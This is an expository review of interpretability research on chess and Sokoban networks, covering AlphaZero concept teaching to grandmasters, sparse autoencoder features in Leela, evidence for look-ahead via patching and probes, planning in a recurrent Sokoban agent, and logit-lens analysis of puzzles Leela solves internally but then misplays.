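Shrinking can change the chosen move even if the concept plays no role. Suppose the next layer gives one move a score of 2a and another a score of a + 1, where a is an activation equal to 1.05. The first move scores higher, 2.10 to 2.05. Shrinking a by 10% changes the scores to 1.89 and 1.945, so the second move is now higher, because the constant 1 didn't shrink. In a puzzle where two moves have close scores, this might produce the right answer by accident.

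Schut and colleagues report no control with random directions. Another useful control would be to shrink the activations by the same amount without adding any direction. If AlphaZero solved more puzzles with the concept edit than with either control, that would be evidence that it uses the human-labelled concept. Because scores worsen at higher edit strengths, we need controls before we can attribute a small edit's effect to the concept. The worse scores don't show that the network ignores the concept, since large edits can push the activations outside their normal range.

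### Four grandmasters

The four participants belong to the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players and have all held a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, which differed from player to player. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept, without help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, together with the lines that AlphaZero's search had calculated for them.
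3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players never learned which puzzles belonged to the same concept, nor did they receive a description of any concept. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, a player developed the bishop directly to e3, a natural move that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move leaves Black's king more vulnerable. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but would be losing without the pawn on h6. After studying this concept, the player solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

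In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2 and can later sacrifice a pawn on b4, right in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common for AlphaZero. Their description mentions exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving piece placement, which would fit many good plans.

The players' results were:

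| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report a 6% gain for the fourth player, which fits a score of 7 out of 16 rather than the 7 out of 15 they list. If that player had 16 puzzles, the pooled result would be 24 out of 52, or 46%, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

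If we treat all 103 answers as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That estimate is optimistic, because answers by the same player or about the same concept aren't independent. Much of the gain also comes from player 1, who solved nothing in the first phase and so couldn't do worse in the third. The other three together went from 13 correct answers out of 40 to 19 out of 39, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

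Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. After teaching, scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors from zero. But that standard error is too small to fit their counts. Scores change by whole puzzles, and the changes must total 11. The least varied changes that fit are five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Even these give a standard error of about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. This is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than the reported standard error implies.

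Random assignment makes it unlikely that the new puzzles were systematically easier. But each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so chance differences in difficulty could easily matter. The lack of a comparison group is a larger problem, because players might have improved on the third set just from working through the first, even if they had never seen AlphaZero's lines.

The grandmasters might also have learned a general lesson, which was to look for quiet or strange-looking moves in every puzzle after seeing AlphaZero prefer them in a dozen. Schut and colleagues mention this kind of priming but think top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. That may be true in ordinary preparation, but in this study the players also had to match one program's choices, and every example they saw contained information about its preferences.

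The scoring makes this explanation more plausible. A player gets no credit for a different move of equal strength, and after seeing AlphaZero's solutions may choose its kind of move without having become better at chess. Even separately trained versions of AlphaZero don't always agree on a move, as in the Ruy Lopez. It would help if a strong independent engine scored each move by how much worse it is than the best one. A player who improved by this measure would have learned to play the positions better, whether or not their moves matched AlphaZero's.

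To test whether players learn a particular concept, one could show one group AlphaZero's lines for concept A and another its lines for concept B, then give both groups new puzzles on each concept. If the learning were concept-specific, each group would improve more on the concept it had studied, whereas general practice, priming and familiarity with AlphaZero's style should raise both scores. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison for their student networks but not for the grandmasters, whose time was very limited. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

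### What learnability shows

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the discovered concepts as "alien, but learnable". The grandmaster results provide some evidence that the concepts are learnable. The description "alien" depends mostly on the novelty filter and the players' reactions. The players called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", but they could follow the plans and explain in ordinary chess terms why the moves were good. Schut and colleagues make the more modest claim that the concepts are unusual combinations of familiar ideas.

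They also graphed the discovered concept's connections with human-labelled and Stockfish concepts to relate it to familiar ones. The concept from the bishop puzzle had a positive connection to space and a negative one from it. They suggest that the plan aims to gain space, which is easier for a player who starts with little. But the strength of a connection depends partly on how often two concepts occur together, and one could find a plausible explanation for almost any combination of signs. The graph is therefore useful for forming hypotheses about what the direction represents, but it doesn't test them.

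If students learn from the prototypes and improve on unseen ones, the prototypes must share some regularity that helps to predict AlphaZero's moves. This goes beyond what an ordinary probe shows. However, the improvement is evidence about the chosen positions. Schut and colleagues use the direction v only to select those positions, and neither the student network nor the grandmasters ever see it.

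Suppose AlphaZero makes a certain kind of queen retreat whenever its king is exposed, while the discovered direction v responds to a blocked centre, which the rest of the network does not use when choosing this move. If a blocked centre usually comes with an exposed king in AlphaZero's games, v will select many positions where the retreat is right. A student can learn the real rule from these positions because the king is visible on the board and the training target is AlphaZero's own move. The student will then do well on unseen prototypes, even though removing v from AlphaZero's activations would not change the move.

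So a concept can be teachable even if the network doesn't use the direction that led researchers to it. AlphaZero may also use a direction that selects too few clear examples for anyone to learn from.

People can also learn from a program's moves without anyone examining its activations. Schut and colleagues mention that a book, *Game Changer*, had already analysed prominent motifs in AlphaZero's games, and that other researchers had asked whether human players were adopting its ideas. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) belongs to a literature on how Go players learn from programs. The grandmasters may therefore have learned from AlphaZero's lines as players learn from any strong opponent's games. To show that the discovered directions help, a study would have to compare examples selected using v with equally difficult examples chosen by a coach from the same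 games.

Researchers could test directly whether AlphaZero uses the discovered directions by editing them. In the bishop puzzle, for instance, they could remove v at layer 19 and compare the drop in the log-odds of the move to g5 with the effect of removing random directions. Each concept has a set of prototypes, so they could test more than one position. The edit should have a similar effect on the other prototypes and much less effect on positions where the concept is absent.

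The prototypes could also show how general a concept is. Lomasov and colleagues point out that the study used only standard chess positions. If v still selected positions that share an idea in Chess960, the concept would be less likely to depend on familiar configurations.

Outside researchers can't run these tests on AlphaZero because its code and games are proprietary. Schut and colleagues also withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. But a researcher could use Leela's public checkpoints to repeat every step, from finding disagreements between checkpoints to applying the teachability filter.

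### Sparse features in Leela

Instead of looking for one direction per position, researchers can try to break down all of a layer's activations into reusable parts, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero's. Since then, the most common tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives its simplest form as

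f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here h is the list of activations, f is a list of features, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from those features. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Unlike the autoencoder that Pálsson and Björnsson used to compress chess positions, this one can have more features than activations, because only a few features are active at a time.

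If h = (3, 3), the autoencoder could rebuild it from one feature along each axis, with a total strength of 3 + 3 = 6. With a single feature of length 1 along the diagonal, it needs a strength of only about 4.24. The penalty is lower with the diagonal feature, so a combination that occurs often in the activations tends to get its own feature.

The contrastive version, like the method of Schut and colleagues, also uses the best line of play from a position. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues more generally that discovering unknown concepts is what sparse autoencoders are good for. Board games are convenient for evaluating sparse autoencoders because a program can check a feature against the rules, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) evaluates them on board-game models.

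Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed application to a strong chess network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They replaced each component of a recent Leela transformer with a sparse approximation. For the components that process each square separately, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input. For the attention components, they used a similar method that also shows which squares the information came from.

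Three chess players then rated samples of the features from 1 to 5 for how consistently each one responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. The sparse features also averaged higher ratings for complexity than the neurons, so simplicity doesn't explain their consistency.

Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for selected features and used a program to test them for precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature.

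| What the feature responds to | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An enemy knight | 100 | 100 |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| The target square of the network's top move | 99.2 | 78.7 |
| A position that the network considers clearly winning | 89.9 | 41.6 |
| A mate-in-one threat by the enemy queen | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5 | 11.6 |

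The features near the top of the table have clear meanings, but some just repeat the input or predict the output. The mate-threat feature is more interesting and harder to interpret. It is active in only a tenth of the cases that fit the rule, and a third of its activations are in cases that don't. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, where several more specific features each cover some of a concept's cases. Splitting would explain the low recall, but not the activations outside the rule.

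Lin and colleagues measured how the network used each feature by removing the feature's contribution during a pass and recording how the probability of a move changed. They also recorded the effect on later features, which let them map the computation behind a particular move. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. They trace the mistake to features that give too much weight to defensive considerations around a pawn on g2, and support this with further edits.

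This is more direct evidence of use than the teaching experiments provide, because the edits act on the discovered features themselves. But the features in the table are all familiar chess relations, partly because Lin and colleagues had to recognise what a feature responds to before they could write a rule to verify it. A feature that represented an unknown idea would have no such rule and might look like noise. The prototypes and teaching tests of Schut and colleagues could help with those features. A researcher could collect positions where an unexplained Leela feature strongly affects the move, teach them to players who don't know how they were selected, and give a comparison group equally difficult positions where the feature has no effect.

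## Probing for look-ahead and planning

McGrath and colleagues found that their probes for mate threats become more accurate in deeper layers of AlphaZero's network. They inferred that the network looks at least one move ahead and models the opponent's possible moves itself, instead of leaving this to the search.

The rise in accuracy has a simpler explanation than look-ahead, which they give when they discuss captures. Convolutions spread information gradually, so early blocks can detect a capture by a nearby piece but not one from across the board. They saw similar gradual increases for many concepts related to threats. We'd expect the same from a network that only recognises patterns on the current board.

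Even an accurate probe can't settle whether a network looks ahead. Chess has no hidden information or randomness, so the best reply, the best move after that and the result with perfect play are functions of the current position. "White's second move in the best line is rook to h4" is therefore a concept in the same sense as "White has the bishop pair". If a probe can decode it, the network has made it accessible, but the probe doesn't show whether the network did so by working through the moves or by recognising a familiar arrangement of pieces.

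One-move mate threats are especially weak evidence of look-ahead because nothing on the board has to change before the mate. Static patterns are harder to rely on when the decisive move works only after other moves have changed the board. Jenner and colleagues used such positions to test Leela for look-ahead.

### Choosing puzzles and corrupted positions

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third.

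They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a principal variation (the best line of play for both sides) of at least three moves. They then filtered the puzzles with Leela and a much smaller chess network of 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

- The small network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
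- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was largely forced.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5%. Most of the others were too easy for the small network to fail.

Activation patching also required a second version of each position, similar to the original but with a different best move. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but hardly affected the small network's, and discarded those that made the position much better for the player. From the rest, it chose the candidate that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The aim was to find changes that matter for reasons a weak network misses.

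### Patching the square of a future move

Leela's policy head scores a move using the final activations on only two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers similarly represent future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, the activations on h4 should affect whether Leela plays the knight to g6.

They ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position, and measured the fall in the log-odds of the correct first move. In early layers, the square where the two positions differ had the largest effect. In late layers, the landing square of the first move had the largest effect, because the policy head reads the move from there. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move was important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88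 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

As a strict control, the effect of the third-move square was compared with the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These maxima averaged only 0.55 in layer 10, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

Given how the corrupted positions were chosen, patching every square in a layer would reduce the correct move's probability to below 10%. A large overall effect is therefore guaranteed, but so much of it need not have come from the square where a piece will land two moves later.

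But patching transfers all the information the network stores on that square, and some of it may have nothing to do with a future move. In the example, the two positions differ on h6, which can affect what a rook on h4 would attack. A network that tracked lines of attack on the current board might store that information on h4 too. To support the claim that the network looks ahead, we also need to know what information is stored on the square and how it affects the choice of move.

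### The link from the third move to the first

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which separately copy information between tokens. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for a position.

When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one carrying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, this is the link from h4 to g6.

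They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, so it's striking that one matters this much. The timing also fits, since the third-move square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first-move square matters most after layer 12.

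Look-ahead also requires some assessment of what the future move achieves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights resemble the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the third-move square. If that move was a rook to h4, for instance, they blocked the rook heads. They left open the link to the square the rook comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself.

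Blocking the heads for the relevant piece type at the relevant square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect. General damage to the network doesn't easily explain this result, because the size of the effect depends on both the square and the type of piece. However, the network would probably use the same heads for a static map of where a rook could go, and Jenner and colleagues expect that these heads have many simpler functions.

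### A two-step probe for the third move

Their probe copies the form of the attention calculation. To predict where the third move lands, it receives the landing square of the first move, t₁, and gives every square y on the board a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y, and U and V are learned matrices that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers. A standard function converts the 64 scores to probabilities. The second step predicts the square the piece moves from, using the same formula with new matrices and the predicted landing square in place of t₁.

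Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, while the same probes reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. They describe the 92% as the accuracy for the third move, but the results they plot are for its landing square, so the accuracy for the complete move may be lower.

The comparison with a random network shows that the probe isn't simply solving the puzzles itself, but not that the activations represent the rook's move as coming after Black's capture. The third move is often already legal in the starting position, and a trained network may mark it as an attractive option for the current turn. The probe could then learn that the third move tends to be the best move other than the one Leela is about to play. One could test this on puzzles where the third move is illegal at the start, for example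 because the piece's path is still blocked. It would also be useful to train the probe on a network that plays reasonable chess but fails these puzzles.

### Combining the three results

The probe alone could be decoding information that the network never uses. Patching shows that Leela uses something on the third-move square, but not what it is. The attention experiments identify a route by which the information reaches the first-move square, where the policy head uses it. All three results involve the same squares at similar depths, which would be surprising if the probe had found only an unused correlate.

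Patching disrupts the activations at a square, which shows only that Leela depends on something there. Jenner and colleagues never changed the third move represented in the activations to a different one. Suppose Leela is choosing between two first moves, and one of them wins only if a rook can follow up on h4. If replacing that rook move in the activations with a harmless one made Leela switch to the other first move, we'd know that the content of the representation matters.

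The selection of puzzles also limits the conclusion. Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that Leela solves, because they couldn't expect it to represent the best line where it would play a different one. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their results don't show how often it does. The 92% applies to largely forced lines in which Leela would also play the third move when its turn came.

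Filtering out puzzles that the small network can solve doesn't isolate look-ahead either. Leela has nearly 300 times as many parameters, so it may solve the remaining puzzles because it has learned more patterns. However, the filters never use the activations on future squares or the attention weights. Sandmann and colleagues make this point about the selection. They also repeated the analyses on puzzles that Leela seems to solve internally before settling on another move.

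The filters also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. When the squares differed, most effects were weaker, and removing the single attention weight had a smaller effect than removing the other 4,095. The single-weight result is therefore mainly evidence about combinations that begin with two moves to the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Leela may have components that specialise in sacrifices.

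### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. He sorted puzzles by which moves share a landing square. The label 112, for example, means that the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice.

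Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect was strong for type 11223 and barely visible for 11233. The seventh move had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, with the seventh near its limit, but the evidence for the seventh move is much weaker than for the third.

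The attention head from the earlier experiments also carried information from the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves to that of the first. It responded most to a pattern in which two consecutive moves land on one square and the next lands on another. The pattern could begin at the first, third or fifth move. Using one mechanism at several points in a line is closer to a general procedure than using a separate rule for each depth. But the hypothesis didn't fit every type of puzzle, and in types 122 and 123 no single head mattered much.

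The results for the opponent's moves are puzzling, because predicting the rook's mate on h4 would seem to require representing Black's capture on g6. Cruz could decode the landing squares of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching them had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where they were separate from the player's squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter in forced lines, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. It's also possible that Leela stores the reply in several places. If it doesn't, the moves that affect its decision are all the player's own, with no explicit representation of the opponent's replies between them.

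Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares different lines, a process they would call search. Cruz looked for such a comparison in puzzles where Leela gave a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves, which began lines A and B. Leela also had to be confident of the next two moves in each line. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met these and several other conditions. Patching the landing square of the third move in line B often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa.

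This is good evidence that both lines affect the output, but it doesn't show that Leela compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. If A and B each have 50% and something lowers B's score by 1, the probability of A rises to 73% even though A's score hasn't changed. Two separate mechanisms, each supporting its own first move, would therefore produce the same result. The attention head handled the two lines independently, with no sign of information passing between them. Cruz acknowledges that his experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

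### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable, and it often helps to work out the whole route in advance. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play by trial and error in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. "Model-free" means that the agent was not given a model of how the game responds to its actions, or a search procedure. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, uses the rules of chess to generate positions.

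The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same weights repeatedly and keeps a memory of its earlier activations. It has three layers and makes three passes, called ticks, before each action. The memory in each layer has 32 activations for each square of the 8×8 board.

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts on every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept takes the value up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the probes predict its behaviour rather than the best solution.

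Most squares are labelled "never", so plain accuracy is misleading. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each of the five values and averages the results. If 80% of squares are labelled "never", a probe that always predicts "never" has a macro F1 of only about 0.18.

Linear probes that read the 32 activations at a square did far better than probes on the raw board. The comparison is a little unfair, since a probe on one square of the input has no information about adjacent walls or boxes. Letting both kinds of probe read a 3×3 patch improved the raw-board probe substantially but barely helped the activation probe, so the network had evidently gathered most of the relevant information at the square itself. But the future behavior of an agent that reacts to each board by fixed rules is also predictable, so these scores don't establish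 planning.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent's plans improve with more computation, which a probe on a single pass can't show. They made the agent stand still for its first five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks of computation while the board stayed the same. Over those ticks, the decoded plans predicted its later behaviour increasingly well. Since the input hadn't changed, the improvement must have come from the extra computation.

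One test of whether longer plans take longer to form used purpose-built levels with a box and a target at the end of a corridor. Another box stands at the entrance, next to another target. Pushing this box onto the nearby target looks sensible but blocks the corridor, making the level unsolvable.

| Corridor length | Extra steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 |
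| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

A search working backwards from the end of the corridor would produce this pattern, and the decoded plans do seem to grow that way. But the network uses convolutions, so information from the far end of a longer corridor needs more ticks to reach the entrance, whether or not the network uses it to plan. A rule that detected a box at the end of a corridor and passed that information from square to square would also need more ticks. The corridor test is therefore strong evidence that the network computes step by step, but weaker evidence that the steps form a plan.

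The decoded plans also changed over time. In some levels, the agent's first plan was to push a box along a short route, which was impossible because the agent couldn't get behind the box. The plan then switched to a longer route. In others, two boxes initially had the same target, and one of them was later given a new one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. These are selected examples from specially built levels, so they show that such revisions occur but not how often.

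### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for movement along the long route to the activations on that route's first square. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

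They tested 200 levels of each kind, with the agent's own path in one and the path of a box in the other. As a control, they repeated the edits with directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the average success rates in percent:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
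| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route in any direction is enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success rate varied widely between the five random probes, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's path. The trained directions still did much better in most cases. The gap was smallest for boxes in layer 1, at about 25 points.

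In another experiment, the edits improved the agent's play. The agent normally failed all 200 levels in a set where an obvious first push blocks a corridor, although it could solve the vast majority with extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues added the direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, and the agent then solved levels without the extra time. This result is especially persuasive because damaging an agent might make it take a detour but is unlikely to make it solve a level it would otherwise fail.

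These edits come much closer to the experiment missing in chess, because they replaced one future action with another and the agent changed its behaviour to match. After the researchers edited the first square of the long route, the rest of the decoded plan usually followed that route too, even on squares they hadn't edited.

### How the plan grows and shrinks

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar Sokoban network that is also recurrent, convolutional and model-free. They found that it stores future moves in particular channels of its memory, which they call path channels. The convolutional filters between these channels encode how each action changes a position on the board, so the filters are in effect part of a learned model of the game.

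Suppose one channel marks the squares from which a box will move to the right. Each time the network applies a filter that copies these marks one square to the right, the route grows by one square. Other filters extend routes backwards from the targets, so the two ends can meet. At an obstacle, the network places a negative value in the channel. The same filters carry this value back along the route, where it erases the last few steps, and an alternative route can then grow in their place. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

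Pattern recognition is a much less natural description of the Sokoban network, because each step of the route follows from the previous one by a rule about what an action does, and the network discards steps that lead nowhere. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism for Leela. Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that their study does not explain precisely how look-ahead works.

### Recurrent and feed-forward networks

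The two bodies of evidence differ partly because the networks have different architectures. The Sokoban agent can apply the same filter repeatedly, and its memory carries an unfinished plan from one action to the next. Leela, a feed-forward network, passes each position through its 15 layers once, whether the win takes one move or ten, and starts over after each move.

If Leela extended a line of moves step by step, it would need the same components in several layers, because a later layer can't reuse the weights of an earlier one. The attention heads whose patterns resemble piece movements are spread fairly evenly through the network. This is consistent with repeated steps of look-ahead, but also with a network in which every stage of computation requires information about where rooks can move.

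A fixed number of layers would also limit how far ahead the network can look, which might explain why evidence for the seventh move is so weak. The evidence may also be weak because seven-move lines rarely matter enough in training for the network to learn them. Comparing Leela networks with different numbers of layers could help distinguish these explanations, since only the first directly predicts that deeper networks look further ahead.

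It's harder to observe look-ahead developing in a feed-forward network. We can't give Leela extra computation on a position within a single pass, so the experiment with extra ticks has no equivalent. The nearest substitute is to test whether moves become decodable in order from one layer to the next. In the five-move puzzles where Cruz probed every move, accuracy generally peaked at layer 13 for each move. But information can appear before the layer where accuracy peaks, so the moves could still become decodable in order.

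Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual network, the general type of network that AlphaZero uses, so recurrence may not be essential for planning. Sokoban suits local computation unusually well, though, because a route consists of neighbouring squares and the walls don't move. In chess, one move can open or close lines across the board, and the opponent chooses every second move.

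### Look-ahead, search and planning

The experiments on Leela don't rule out that the network has memorised combinations of moves, a possibility between calculating moves and recognising a static pattern. Experienced players know many combinations by heart. A player who recognises one may think of the knight sacrifice, the capture and the rook's mate as a unit, and play the sacrifice because it leads to mate, without calculating anything. A network that had memorised such combinations would represent the third move and use it to choose the first, so it would pass all the tests that Jenner and colleagues applied.

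This would count as look-ahead under the definition used so far, because a represented future move affects the present choice, but not if look-ahead requires working out the consequences of a move in an unfamiliar position. The special role of sacrifices and the differences between types of puzzle fit a store of learned combinations quite well, but they also fit a general procedure with specialised parts.

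To distinguish these possibilities, we need to test the network on combinations it can't have memorised. One could alter a piece far from the action so that a familiar sacrifice fails only because of an unusual reply. If Leela detects this, and edits show that it does so through the changed reply, memorised combinations become a much less likely explanation. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. In similar tests, the Sokoban agent formed workable plans in levels with more boxes than it had trained on, and even when the agent itself was missing from the board.

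Saying that a network performs "search" or "planning" is an even stronger claim, and researchers differ on what it requires. Jenner and colleagues use "search" to mean comparing several lines of play. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the environment, which would exclude the Sokoban agent by definition. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and accept any method of prediction.

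By their definition, the Sokoban agent can reasonably be said to plan. The edits support the first and last conditions, while the evidence that it evaluates plans comes mostly from watching it abandon bad routes. The evidence that Leela evaluates plans is weaker. Blocking the consequences of the third move changes the first move, but nobody has shown that Leela constructs a line, finds a flaw in it and turns to another within a single forward pass.

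## Solutions the network computes but does not play

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only on puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those experiments on puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its earlier layers seems to contain the right move. They first posted the study in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and renamed it *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* after adding many experiments. They conclude that the network can work out a winning combination and still play a safer, losing move because its last layers override the solution.

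### The logit lens

Leela's policy head normally takes only the last layer's output as input. The logit lens applies the same policy head to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Unlike a probe, the lens has no weights to train, so it can't learn the answer from labels.

Each of Leela's layers has an attention step, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. The layer adds the output of each step to the activations h and then rescales them:

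h′ = Norm(αh + Attention(h))

h″ = Norm(αh′ + FeedForward(h′))

Here α is a constant. To read layer 8, Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of both steps to zero in every later layer but kept the rescaling, so that the activations reached the policy head in roughly the form it normally receives. They left out the constants that the rescaling usually adds. Keeping these constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

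The 15 layers have numbers from 0 to 14. Sandmann and colleagues used the lens to turn each layer into a player, which always chose its most probable move, and held a tournament between them. They also entered the players on Lichess. The table shows some of the Elo ratings:

| Layer read by the lens | Tournament | Lichess, rapid games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input, before layer 0 | 351 | 492 |
| 0 | 609 | 617 |
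| 4 | 908 | 791 |
| 8 | 1030 | 954 |
| 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

The tournament rating rises by only 87 points between layers 8 and 11, then by 1,151 over the last three layers. The jump begins at layer 12, which contains the main look-ahead head from the earlier experiments.

Middle layers with low ratings may still contain a lot of useful information, because the policy head, like a linear probe, can read information only in certain forms.

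### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the correct first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one example, White can capture on c8 with the queen, giving it up to force a back-rank mate. The table shows the probabilities, in percent, of this move and of the one Leela prefers, a queen capture on a7:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
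| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes c8 | 35.1 | 72.8 | 30.3 | 61.5 | 54.1 | 28.7 |
| Queen takes a7 | 58.4 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 23.1 | 63.7 |

The correct move leads at every layer from 3 to 13. After the capture on a7, Stockfish puts White 4.6 pawns behind.

To collect more examples, Sandmann and colleagues filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, again requiring Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and a similar selection produced 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison.

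We can't infer from these counts how often Leela forgets a solution, because the filters determine the mix of puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles of varying difficulty, Leela solved 88.6%. The published percentages imply that about 450 of its failures, or roughly two in five, were forgotten puzzles. Applying the lens to four other Leela networks of different sizes also revealed forgotten puzzles.

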